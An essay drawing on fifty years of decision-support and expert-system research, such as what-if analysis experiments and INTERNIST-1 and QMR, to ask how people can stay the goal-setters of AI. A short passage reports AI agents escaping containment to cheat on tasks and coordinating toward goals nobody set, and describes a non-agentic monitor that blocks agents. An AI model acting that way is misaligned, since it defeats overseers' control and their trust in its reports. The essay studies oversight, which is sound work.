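# Lessons from decision support systems for keeping humans as the goal-setters of AI

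## What does it mean for people to set the goals, and why look at decision support systems?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that works out answers or plans but does not act on them. A person asks, reads the result and decides what to do. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in pursuit of a goal without a person approving each step. Some of the people most worried about powerful AI want developers to build it as a tool, so that people still choose the goals.

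Since the 1970s, managers, doctors and others have worked this way with decision support systems (software that supplies data, models or advice for a decision that a person still makes) and expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from expert knowledge stored as rules or weighted links). The software did the calculations and a person, at least officially, made the decision. There are now about fifty years of evidence on how people handle that role, much of it gathered by researchers who were not thinking about AI safety.

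### The tool, the agent and two current proposals

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, gave the distinction its best-known form. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that in his view assumed advanced AI would be an agent. According to the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he had apparently introduced the idea in a July 2011 commentary on his conversation with Jaan Tallinn that May.

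His example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another. The general version, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, comes down to two short programs:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, given the data it already has. It then shows the user that action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that score well.
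- An agent makes the same calculation. It then carries out the action.

The first step is the same for a tool and an agent, so a programmer who can separate the steps can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky thought this made tools much safer. A tool is instructed only to work out what would maximise P, not to maximise it in the world, so it has no reason to trick the person reading the screen. He conceded that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. If the user does not notice, the wrong action follows just as it would with an agent, so the arrangement's safety depends on the user as well as the software.

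Karnofsky was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think, because picking a good answer out of all possible ones is itself optimisation. Karnofsky found this vague, and replied that ordinary software optimises and then just displays the result. His readers objected, more practically, that people can easily turn a tool into an agent and will want to, because agents are faster. Karnofsky's own scheme allowed some flexibility on this point. He suggested that a tool might at first only propose collecting more data, and that its operators could later drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended.

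In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to stop developers from building systems that have all three. He thinks they should instead build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but does not combine all three, and which people can control to a degree that matches its capability. This category is looser than Karnofsky's, because a highly autonomous system could still qualify if its scope were narrow enough. Decision support systems resemble Karnofsky's stricter kind, which displays information and does not act.

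In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system with no agency. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions, and both represent uncertainty explicitly. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and research how to build smarter AI safely.

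The checking role has since become more prominent. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, lists events that have given him a motive for this work, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

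*AI Safety* (2026) describes the current design. Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent can act, the surrounding software queries a non-agentic "Predictor" for the likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are. The Predictor's training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that it doesn't reward the Predictor for what its predictions cause, so the Predictor should have no incentive to manipulate anyone towards an outcome. In this role, people don't need to read each answer, and instead set how much risk is tolerable.

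One reader of the 2025 paper doubted that agency is a property of the model. He wrote that an AI trained to grade chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves" rather than "classifications". Bengio and colleagues partly agree, and warn that a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal and feeding back the results of each step. Both Karnofsky's tool and Bengio's therefore depend on someone continuing to choose not to use them this way.

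### What decision support systems were

By the late 1960s large companies had computers for payroll, billing and stock control, and had begun to build management information systems on top of them. Few of these succeeded. *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research* (Arnott and Pervan, 2005) recounts that managers got reports several dozen pages thick that held little they could use. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the systems failed because designers had never asked what kinds of decisions managers make, and proposed a grid for classifying those decisions.

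One side of the grid runs from structured to unstructured decisions, an idea they took from Herbert Simon. Simon divided deciding into three phases, which he called intelligence (noticing that something needs a decision), design (working out the options) and choice. A decision is fully structured if someone can write rules for all three phases. It is unstructured if nobody can write them for any, and semi-structured if one or two phases resist. The other side comes from the management theorist Robert Anthony and runs from operational control, which means getting specific tasks done, through management control, which means seeing that the organisation uses its resources well, to strategic planning. These are some of their examples from the corners and the middle:

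| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Entering orders; reordering stock | Budget analysis; short-term forecasts | Mix of a tanker fleet; siting a factory |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Mergers; new products |

Almost all the computing effort of the time had gone into the top left cell. Gorry and Scott Morton thought the decisions that mattered to a company lay along the bottom, and wanted systems there that would work with the manager's judgement. Anthony's definition of strategic planning begins with deciding on the organisation's objectives and changes to them. So goal-setting, in the sense that matters for AI, belongs in the bottom right cell, where the software of 1971 was least useful.

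The working paper calls these new systems "Management Decision Systems". The version published in the *Sloan Management Review* the same year used "decision support system", apparently for the first time in print, according to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*. By then Michael Scott Morton had built one. In 1966, marketing and production managers used it to plan the manufacture of laundry equipment together, working at a 21-inch screen with a light pen. A slow modem connected the screen to two mainframes.

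As the word "support" suggests, *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) describes the systems as an adjunct that would extend decision makers' capabilities without replacing them. The machine usually handled the structured parts of a problem and the human handled the rest. *Decision Support Systems* (Ginzberg and Stohr, 1982) defines decision support as being for situations where it is "not possible or not desirable" to automate the whole decision. This definition leaves an important ambiguity about why people stay in charge. If they do so only because the machine cannot yet do the job, they will lose that position once somebody improves the machine. A better machine would not affect their position if the reason is that people ought to be in charge.

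Gorry and Scott Morton leaned towards the first reason. They wrote that the line between structured and unstructured decisions "is moving down over time." Their example was reordering stock, which had once required a skilled, well-paid middle manager. Companies then adopted a formula for how many units to order at a time, √(2DK/h), where D is yearly demand, K is the cost of placing an order and h is the cost of keeping one unit for a year. The formula beat most managers on standard items. Gorry and Scott Morton added that building a support system speeds up this movement, because the builders have to study how the manager decides and turn what they can into rules. They didn't see this as a threat, since they thought ten more problems were waiting for the manager's attention for every one solved.

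The grid was an argument about how to spend a computing budget, and the evidence for it was late and partial. *An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* reports a laboratory study with MBA students. The information needed varied by type of system, as the framework predicts, but the students' ability to distinguish the features of that information depended on their cognitive style and on how the experimenters presented the material. The study did not test whether decision support improved anyone's decisions.

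Builders of expert systems tried to put a specialist's knowledge into a program, as with INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Konsynski and colleagues say that such a system succeeds best when it replaces the human decision maker completely, and that many only assist because the problems proved too hard. A decision support system, by contrast, should let users explore a problem and draw their own conclusions. Arnott and Pervan call this a "fundamental tension" between artificial intelligence and decision support. Both kinds of system belong in the same history because they could look alike in daily use, where a doctor or manager still read the output and signed the order. But a user who receives a finished conclusion has less to do than one who receives a model to experiment with, and perhaps less basis for disagreeing.

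### Purpose, objective and query

"People set the goals" can mean that they set the purpose, the objective or the query. Suppose a family is driving to see a grandmother. Their purpose is what they want in the end, a pleasant afternoon together. Their objective is the measurable stand-in that the route planner optimizes for, the shortest travel time. Their query is the request they type: her address, by car, leaving at ten.

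Any one of these can be wrong while the others are fine. If the family types in the grandmother's old address, the query is wrong. If the quickest road is winding and the child arrives carsick, the query and the answer were right, but travel time was a poor stand-in for a pleasant afternoon. If the grandmother has a cold and would have preferred a phone call, the family should reconsider the purpose of the trip, because no route will help.

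Goal-setting covers choosing and revising all three, and typing the query is only the most visible part. Most drivers never choose an objective; they keep the default that the software's designers chose. Karnofsky's two-step program includes a parameter P from the start, but its description doesn't specify who picked it. The reordering formula has the same gap. It minimises the combined cost of ordering and storage, which is a sensible objective for a warehouse, but somebody first has to decide whether the purpose of the business calls for keeping generous stocks so as never to disappoint a customer.

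Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject concerns control over the AI and rarely says what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody is in control of the sunrise, which happens regardless, or of winning the lottery, which no one can reliably bring about. By this definition, a person with a perfectly obedient tool might still not be in control, because she cannot form a workable goal for it or cannot use its answers to achieve what she wanted.

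The definition includes being able to reset goals. A job applicant who is turned down can send out more applications or give up on the job and take early retirement. Someone who can do neither has lost control of that part of life, whatever the technology involved. Chin and colleagues, like Gorry and Scott Morton, draw on Anthony to arrange goals in a hierarchy, in which operational goals serve tactical ones, tactical goals serve strategic ones, and ideals are at the top. They say that what counts as "reliably" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal, so the definition will not settle borderline cases by itself.

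Being able to reset goals matters to tool users because seeing an answer often changes what they want to ask. Builders of decision support systems found this early. Peter Keen, one of the field's founders, argued in 1980 that the term "decision support system" applied only where a final system could emerge through learning and evolution, with the user, the builder and the system each changing the others. A manager could not completely specify the system in advance. If Keen is right, people work out what they want as they use a tool, rather than starting with finished goals, and proposals for tool AI need to leave room for this.

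### What the older record can and cannot test

Proposals to keep people as goal-setters assume that people can say what they want. The driver who changes "some parameters" has to know which ones. Gorry and Scott Morton already doubted whether managers could do this. They wrote that in unstructured decisions, people may be unsure even how to tell a good solution from a bad one, and that managers use most of the important models without ever having put them into words. They thought companies had plenty of technical skill but lacked people who could draw those models out of managers.

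The proposals also assume that people can judge the answers they get back. Karnofsky's misinterpreted question is harmless if the user spots the mistake. Researchers can test this assumption directly with decision support and expert systems by comparing what users do with good and bad advice, in some cases against a known right answer.

People also have to remain the ones who set the goals. Karnofsky pointed out in 2012 that practically all software could run as a tool. One of his readers replied that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long", and gave autopilots and trading algorithms as examples. Business software is a fair place to check who was right, because the companies using it were free to keep a person involved or not, and stood to gain or lose money by the choice.

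This history cannot show whether Bengio's training method will keep a Predictor free of goals of its own, or whether a tool far more capable than its user could mislead that user without anyone intending it, because the systems it covers were much simpler. Scott Morton's managers used a planning model of one product line, and a patient person could have checked its sums by hand. No system of that period could discuss any subject in ordinary language or forecast how a user would react to the wording of an answer.

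The difference in power between decision support systems and modern AI affects some lessons more than others. We can learn little about a system that takes plain English from the trouble users had with command languages and cramped screens. But people's difficulty choosing between two good things should carry over, because it doesn't depend on the software. Checking answers probably gets harder as they go further beyond what the user knows. If so, people will, if anything, miss more of an AI's errors than they missed of a simple program's.

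Researchers in the field have also complained about gaps in the evidence. In 1982, Ginzberg and Stohr complained that researchers were retreating from the central issue, whether decisions got better, because decision quality is hard to measure. Arnott and Pervan later reviewed 1,020 articles on decision support published between 1990 and 2003. Almost half did not use research on human judgement and decision-making to design or analyse their projects. The articles also poorly identified the clients and users of the systems they studied, so for many of these systems it is hard to tell from the published work who was supposed to make the decisions.

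## Did managers decide better when they directed the software themselves?

The researchers who did measure decision quality mostly put people in charge of simulated companies, where a computer can score every decision in dollars. Their results were mixed. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, noted that claims for the software had relied largely on anecdotes and case studies, and reviewed the few laboratory experiments. People with decision support performed better in six of the eleven studies in that review, no differently in four and worse in one, according to Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2001) in *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations*. Benbasat and Nault (1990), in *An Evaluation of Empirical Research in Managerial Support Systems*, covered studies from 1981 to 1988, including work on expert systems and on software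 for group decisions. Later researchers cite both reviews as showing mixed results.

A tally like this is only a rough guide, because an experiment with few participants can easily find "no difference" when there is a modest benefit. The length of an experiment also matters. Sharda and colleagues ran their own experiment in two sections of a business strategy course, where three-person teams managed simulated companies for eight weeks. The section with decision support made significantly better decisions. Its teams also took longer to decide at first, and the gap closed only after the third week, so a one-afternoon experiment would have tested people who were still learning the tool. But one whole section got the software and the other did not, so some of the difference may have come from the classes themselves.

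### What-if analysis in a simulated factory

The most direct test of people steering a tool comes from what-if analysis, in which the user thinks of every plan and the software only works out the consequences. The user enters a possible plan, the software uses a model of the business to predict the result, and the user changes something and tries again. Changing a spreadsheet cell to see what happens to the total is an example.

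People who built these systems rated what-if analysis highly. *A Look Toward the Future* (Hosack, Hall and colleagues, 2012), a history by researchers in the field, says that it "turned out to be vastly superior" for solving problems compared with older computing, where a manager submitted a job and waited hours or days for the printout. Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann instead compared what-if analysis with having no such tool.

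In *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (1994), they had people act as managers of a simulated factory and plan its production, with and without what-if analysis. In each period a manager chose how much to make and how many workers to employ, and tried to keep total cost down. Three formulas set the cost:

- Changing the workforce costs about $64.30 × (workers hired or laid off)².
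- The cost of overtime rises with the square of the gap between output and what the workforce can make in normal hours.
- The cost of stock rises with the square of the gap between the stock and a target level.

Suppose a period starts with 441 workers, who can make about 2,500 units in normal hours. Stock is at its target of 320 units, and customers want 2,500. The manager decides to make 2,600, perhaps because she expects demand to grow. Making the extra 100 units in overtime costs about $7,900. Hiring the 17 workers needed to make them in normal hours costs $64.30 × 17², or about $18,600. Either way, 100 unsold units go into stock, which adds about $200. Overtime is cheaper, at about $8,100 against $18,800.

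But that answer covers only one period. If demand rises to 2,600 and stays there, three periods of overtime cost about $23,700, and she would have done better to hire. Because the formula squares the number of people hired in a period, she would also have saved by starting early and spreading out the hiring. Hiring one worker a period for 17 periods costs about $1,100 in total, though she would need some overtime in the meantime. A good plan therefore requires looking several periods ahead. What-if analysis correctly calculates the cost of any plan the manager enters, but it doesn't suggest a better plan if she only thinks of quick fixes.

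What-if analysis made no statistically significant difference to the quality of participants' decisions, but they thought it was significantly more effective than deciding unaided.

A tool that makes no difference on average may still help some people and hurt others. *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991) reported an earlier production scheduling task in which what-if analysis improved performance for about half of the subjects and worsened it for the rest. All but one subject believed it helped, and those who were mistaken kept believing so even after seeing results that showed they had done worse.

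Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, again found that what-if analysis had no significant effect on decisions, although participants strongly believed it did. In both of the 1994 papers, people took significantly longer when they used what-if analysis, with no detectable improvement in their decisions on average.

In Davis and Kottemann's second experiment, people could use what-if analysis and also consult a simple decision rule, a formula that recommended what to do. Following the rule would have saved them a lot of money, but they judged it no more effective than their own what-if analysis. People in the first experiment had also misjudged the help they were given, perceiving a benefit where there was no reliable one.

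Davis and Kottemann (1995), in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, complain that decision makers have "stubbornly resisted" decision rules for years, although the rules could improve performance on many kinds of task. This is roughly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It is also an easily overlooked drawback of keeping people in charge, because people who see no advantage in a better rule are likely to keep making decisions themselves and do worse as a result.

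### The illusion of control

Davis and Kottemann's explanation comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who in 1975 described an "illusion of control". In games of skill, people who practise, make choices and take an active part usually do better. Langer found that people also expected to do better when she added practice, choice and active involvement to games of chance, where they make no difference. For example, someone who picks her own lottery numbers may feel surer of winning than someone who is handed a ticket.

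Users of what-if analysis type in numbers, read the results, adjust and try again, which resembles skill. Davis, Kottemann and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*, suggest that the typing itself might inflate users' confidence. Alternatively, they suggest, users may become overconfident because they have seen some good outcomes among the many they simulated, and people judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine.

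They designed an experiment to separate the effects of active involvement and imaginability. Everyone would see the inputs for ten scenarios, but only half would type them in, and only half would see the predicted outcomes, in all four combinations. Active involvement would be the cause if typing raised confidence without the outcomes being shown, and imaginability would be the cause if seeing the outcomes raised it without typing. The 1996 paper presents only the plan, with no results, so it doesn't establish the cause. The answer would matter to a designer because a tool that fills in the scenarios automatically would remove the typing but still show the attractive outcomes.

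Not every experiment shows a general rise in confidence. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, people managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of the people had an optional what-if tool. In general, neither their performance nor their confidence differed significantly from the control group's. But the best-performing and worst-performing quarters of the what-if users were both significantly more confident than their counterparts without the tool. For the best performers this was reasonable. The worst performers apparently gained confidence from the tool even though they still made poor decisions, and they are the people who most need to know that they're doing badly.

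### Spending the help on saving effort

In *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (1992), Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat explain that experiments had not borne out designers' assumption that people with more processing power would analyse problems in more depth and so decide better. They proposed that people trade off the quality of a decision against the effort of making it. A tool that lightens the work lets its user either put the spare effort into a deeper analysis or work less.

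The evidence began with three experiments in a doctoral thesis by Todd, in *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids* (1988). His subjects chose between options that each had several attributes, as a person might choose an apartment by rent, size and distance from work, and they talked aloud as they did it so that he could follow their reasoning. There are several ways to make such a choice:

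- Elimination by aspects: take one attribute, such as rent, and discard every apartment over the limit. Then do the same with the next attribute until few are left.
- Conjunctive: take one apartment at a time and check that it meets a minimum standard on everything.
- Additive difference: compare two apartments attribute by attribute, add up the advantages and disadvantages, and keep the winner for the next comparison.

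Elimination is quick, but it can reject the best apartment for being ten dollars over the rent limit. Adding up differences lets size and quiet make up for a slightly high rent, but it is much more work, particularly with twenty apartments.

In Todd's first experiment, with five or ten options, people with the decision aid changed their strategy but generally behaved as if they wanted to minimise effort. The effect was stronger in the second, with ten or twenty options. Almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it used the conjunctive method. People with the aid used it to follow a different easy strategy, and did not process significantly more information in either experiment.

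Another possible reading was that people wanted to do the careful analysis but the aid wasn't good enough at it. So for the third experiment Todd rebuilt the aid to make the additive difference strategy easier and elimination harder. People then moved towards the additive strategy. They had been willing to weigh everything up, but it had been too much trouble with the earlier aid.

Todd and Benbasat published the effort account in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (1991). Their *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* (1999) turned it into advice for designers, who can guide users towards a better strategy by changing how much effort each one takes. This is probably the most useful practical result in this literature, because it doesn't depend on telling people to think harder. It also complicates the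 idea that the user directs the software, since the designer has largely determined which strategy the user will pick.

Chu and Spires (2000) objected that effort alone cannot explain why people change strategy. They argued that people also consider how good a decision each strategy is likely to produce, and that researchers must study effort and decision quality together. The factory experiments support them. What-if analysis took longer than deciding without it, and a ready-made rule would presumably have been less work, so people who cared only about effort would have followed the rule. People probably do weigh effort against quality but misjudge the quality, so they work hard at a method that feels effective.

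### Where the software did help

Decision support clearly improved results in several studies, including some in real companies. Lilien and colleagues list three company examples. At United Airlines, air cargo salespeople who used a program to allocate their sales effort were selling 8% more than others after six months. ABB Electric, which made transformers, used a model to choose which customers to pursue in two of its sales districts. In a year when industry sales fell by 15%, ABB's sales rose by 18% and 12% in those districts and fell by 10% in the territory without the model. The drug company Syntex enlarged and redeployed its sales force on a model's advice and recorded a continuing gain of $25 million a year. Lilien and colleagues point out that such field studies lack experimental control. Companies also write up their successes more readily than their failures, and the ABB and Syntex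 cases both came from work that won a prize.

Two laboratory studies of advertising budgets suggest that software helps when a decision's effects don't carry over into later periods. Dipankar Chakravarti and colleagues found in 1979 that people decided better before they got the software than after. In their study, advertising in one period went on affecting sales in later ones. Shelby McIntyre found in 1982, in a study without this carryover, that software users earned higher and steadier profits. The studies used different programs, which could also explain the different results, but the pattern fits the factory, where a worker hired today is still on the payroll next month.

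Delayed effects can't be the only explanation. In a marketing game that also ran over several periods, Gerrit van Bruggen and colleagues gave some players a what-if model that predicted sales and market share, and those players earned higher profits than the ones without it. Affisco and Chanin (1990), in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*, found that two production modules improved small groups' performance in the second year of a business game. Simpler help also worked in *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* (1974), where 22 graduate students spent a weekend planning production and those who got the data summarised with basic statistics made better decisions.

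Lilien and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments. They turned the ABB and Syntex cases into exercises for 112 MBA students working in pairs. Every pair had the same data and Excel, and some also had the company's model. Giving every pair Excel made the test fairer than most, since a real manager without a special model still has a spreadsheet.

In the ABB exercise, students picked 20 customers for an extra marketing campaign. A sales manager in the case recommended the 20 biggest. Everyone also read about a consultant's idea of targeting customers who were undecided between ABB and a competitor, but only the pairs with the model could calculate who those were. In the Syntex exercise, students decided how many salespeople to employ and which drugs they should promote. Here the model recommended an allocation and showed its expected profit. The researchers used what had happened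 at the two companies to estimate what each plan would have earned.

| | ABB: extra sales | Syntex: profit |
|---|---|---|
| Management's existing advice or plan | $4.9 million | $241 million |
| Average pair without the model | $3.2 million | $253 million |
| Average pair with the model | $5.1 million | $268 million |
| Best possible | $6.9 million | $276 million |

The model improved results in both exercises, but in the ABB exercise it helped mostly by preventing a mistake. Pairs without it did much worse than if they had just followed the sales manager's list. They moved away from the biggest customers but chose only about six undecided ones, no more than were already on the list. They seem to have accepted the consultant's idea without being able to carry it out. Pairs with the model found about 13 undecided customers and still beat the list only slightly.

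In the successful studies, the software generally supplied something that people could not easily work out for themselves, such as how customers would respond or which of thousands of allocations earned the most. In the factory, what-if analysis calculated the cost of plans managers had already thought of, but managers still had to find better ones themselves. This probably explains much of the difference in results. The explanation is uncomfortable for anyone who wants people to direct the software, because the Syntex model, which came closest to the best possible result, also prescribed what its users should do.

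The students were poor judges of the help they had received. Those with the ABB model were no more satisfied with their decisions than those without it, and thought they had learned slightly less, though students with the Syntex model were more satisfied. Van Bruggen's players with an accurate model earned more than players with an inaccurate one, but did not find their model more useful or feel more confident. The published version of the ABB and Syntex study, *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, concludes that managers may benefit from a good system considerably more than they realize. Davis and Kottemann's what-if users had overestimated how much their tool helped. Users' opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether a tool helps them, and a company that relies on them to decide whether to keep its software could easily make the wrong choice.

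Outside experts did not do much better. Lilien and colleagues asked three senior professors to grade the students' recommendations without knowing who had used a model. Their grades did not distinguish the two groups. The length of the written justification influenced the grades most, and some pairs simply tended to write long reports. A senior manager who reads a subordinate's proposal is in much the same position. Ramon Aldag and Daniel Power's earlier study of strategic decisions found no benefit from decision support, but it relied on the opinions of three raters, which casts some doubt on that finding too.

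The people in these studies were pursuing a goal that somebody else had chosen. The factory managers had to minimise cost, and the formula assigned the same cost to laying off 17 people as to hiring them. A real manager might think the layoffs were worse, but acting on that view in the experiment would only have lost her money. In the Syntex exercise the tool matched the goal even more closely, because the model was working towards exactly the number used to score the students. The researchers calculated the scores with the same sales estimates that the model used to find its recommendation, which they justified by showing that Syntex's actual results had closely followed those estimates. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to state an objective for the tool first, and may state it badly.

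So these experiments test whether people can direct a tool towards a given goal, not whether they can choose the goal. There is little evidence on higher-level decisions, and it is indirect. Tor Guimaraes and colleagues surveyed users of decision support systems in 1992 and found that they reported more success when the task was structured and not too difficult, and when the system served lower-level control rather than strategic planning, in which an organisation sets its objectives.

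## What happened when doctors were given diagnostic expert systems?

Unlike the students in those business games, doctors bring their own goal to a diagnostic program. They want to know what is wrong with the patient, and hardly anyone would dispute that goal. They also already know a lot about medicine. Diagnostic programs are therefore a fairly clean test of whether experts who know what they want can get it by querying a machine. In the best-documented attempt, a team at the University of Pittsburgh built a program that ran the whole diagnosis, and some of its members later rebuilt it as a set of tools for doctors to direct.

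### How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis

Randolph Miller joined the INTERNIST-1 project as a medical student in 1973 and recounted its history in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010). The project's medical expert was Jack Myers, a former head of Pittsburgh's department of medicine. He had a photographic memory, and the best clinicians sought him out for their hardest cases. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, had Myers think aloud while solving hard cases and tried to program the same reasoning. Their first program worked from the causes of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case, and they abandoned it after a year.

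INTERNIST-1 compared the patient with stored profiles of diseases. Each profile listed findings, such as symptoms, test results or facts like the patient's age. To write a profile, a volunteer spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles about a disease and kept only the findings that at least two separate groups had reliably reported.

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) explain the numbers attached to each finding in a disease's profile. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The two can differ greatly. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 because a large majority of patients have it, but an evoking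 strength of 0 because so many other illnesses also cause it. A third number, import, measures how important it is to explain the finding and doesn't vary by disease.

The program converted these numbers into points for and against each disease:

| Number | Patient has the finding and the disease explains it (evoking strength) | Disease usually causes the finding but the patient lacks it (frequency) | Patient has the finding but the disease doesn't explain it (import) |
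|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and tenderness over the liver. Each has an evoking strength of 2 for alcoholic hepatitis, so together they add 30 points. Jaundice adds 4 and loss of appetite adds 1. The absence of fever subtracts 15. She also has arthritis, which isn't in the profile. If its import is 3, it subtracts another 10, leaving alcoholic hepatitis with a score of 10.

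INTERNIST-1 ranked every candidate disease in this way and then identified the top disease's rivals. Two diseases were rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Two liver diseases that both explain the jaundice are usually rivals, while a liver disease and gout usually aren't, because the patient may well have both. If the top disease led its nearest rival by at least 90 points, the program concluded that the patient had it. Otherwise it asked for more findings, choosing questions to confirm the leader, eliminate weak candidates or separate close ones, depending on how far apart the scores were. After reaching a conclusion, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and repeated the process on the rest. It could not revise a conclusion if later evidence contradicted it.

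INTERNIST-1's developers tested it on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, which contained 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, including those it ranked first but did not confirm. The hospital's own doctors had got 28 right, and the experts who discussed the cases in print had got 35. The program's result was impressive for a scoring scheme that its developers called ad hoc, though the comparison slightly favoured the program because they had left out cases with diseases it didn't yet cover. They concluded that it was not reliable enough for use with patients. Its most common fault was attributing findings to the wrong cause.

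### What it took to ask a question

The doctor had to describe the patient in the program's vocabulary, which had about 3,550 findings in 1982 and eventually 5,000. Each finding had a fixed form, with the part of the body first and the details last, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". In one sample consultation, the user typed in 50 findings that the patient had and 15 that she lacked. INTERNIST-1 narrowed the diagnosis to two liver diseases, then prompted the user for information about the fats in her blood.

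According to Miller, a typical case took 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the case notes, type in the findings and watch the program work. The user also needed an account on a computer at Stanford, which required support from a federal grant. A full consultation with MYCIN, Stanford's program for advising on infections, could also have taken half an hour to an hour when its computer was busy, and doctors would have had to type their answers.

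INTERNIST-1 had no way to record the order of events, so a doctor could enter a case perfectly by the program's rules and still leave out the most useful clue. Pain that begins around the navel, moves to the lower right and is followed within hours by a fever suggests appendicitis. In Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, the fever and lower-right pain might come first and last a long time before the pain around the navel appears. Miller notes that the two cases would have looked identical when entered, except that one would include "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic".

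### Giving up the Greek Oracle

In the mid-1980s the team split over what to do about these weaknesses. Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, which was meant to diagnose better by reasoning about time, anatomy and severity. Myers lost patience with the amount of new medical knowledge this required. He said he had already given ten years' work to the old knowledge base and did not have a hundred more. He and Miller kept the knowledge base as it was and changed how doctors used it.

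Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, named the old approach, in which the doctor submits the whole case, waits, and receives an answer. They believed that this model was too ambitious and had contributed to doctors' reluctance to accept diagnostic programs. In a later history, Miller added a practical objection: doctors rarely lose all their ability when they meet a hard case, so a program that starts the diagnosis from scratch repeats a lot of work they can already do. Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020), in *What does it mean to provide decision support to a responsible and competent expert?*, describe the oracle more harshly, as a "magical" tool whose recommendations doctors must follow. INTERNIST-1 never had that authority, since doctors could ignore its conclusions, but they had little part in reaching them.

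Miller also thought doctors should stay in charge and a program should only ever be an adjunct, because diagnosis involves drawing out the story of a patient's illness over time and sometimes trying a treatment to see what happens. His argument is mostly about what programs can't do, so it gets weaker if a program learns to take a good history.

The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer and answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook and ask which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus, or which diseases resemble gout. She could also enter a diagnosis such as diabetes and get a list of findings to check for complications in the eyes, kidneys and heart. QMR could still analyze a full case in the style of INTERNIST-1, but this was now one option among several.

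QMR also had a function, between the textbook and the full analysis, for combining a few findings. Miller's example combines fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR quickly returned 135 ranked possibilities. The first was subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and the list included a leukaemia and a complicated form of rheumatoid arthritis further down. The doctor then had to do most of the narrowing. William Schwartz, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) that long lists like this work best as checklists to make sure the doctor hasn't overlooked anything.

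QMR could also criticise a diagnosis that the doctor proposed. It listed:

- the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained;
- findings that the diagnosis would lead one to expect but the patient lacked;
- findings nobody had mentioned yet that would be worth checking next.

In one example, a 30-year-old woman had joint pain, fever, a rash across the cheeks and several other signs of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. When a doctor suggested lupus, QMR reported that two findings, visible blood in the urine and a raised creatinine level, did not fit. Both point to a kidney problem, and the program suggested lupus nephritis, the kidney disease that lupus can cause, as a related diagnosis. It also named blood tests that could help confirm lupus. Schwartz and his colleagues thought this kind of criticism was a sensible use of the technology, because a program can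 examine a doctor's plan far more easily than it can produce one.

QMR was thus close to tool AI, since the doctor chose the query and could follow up on any part of the answer.

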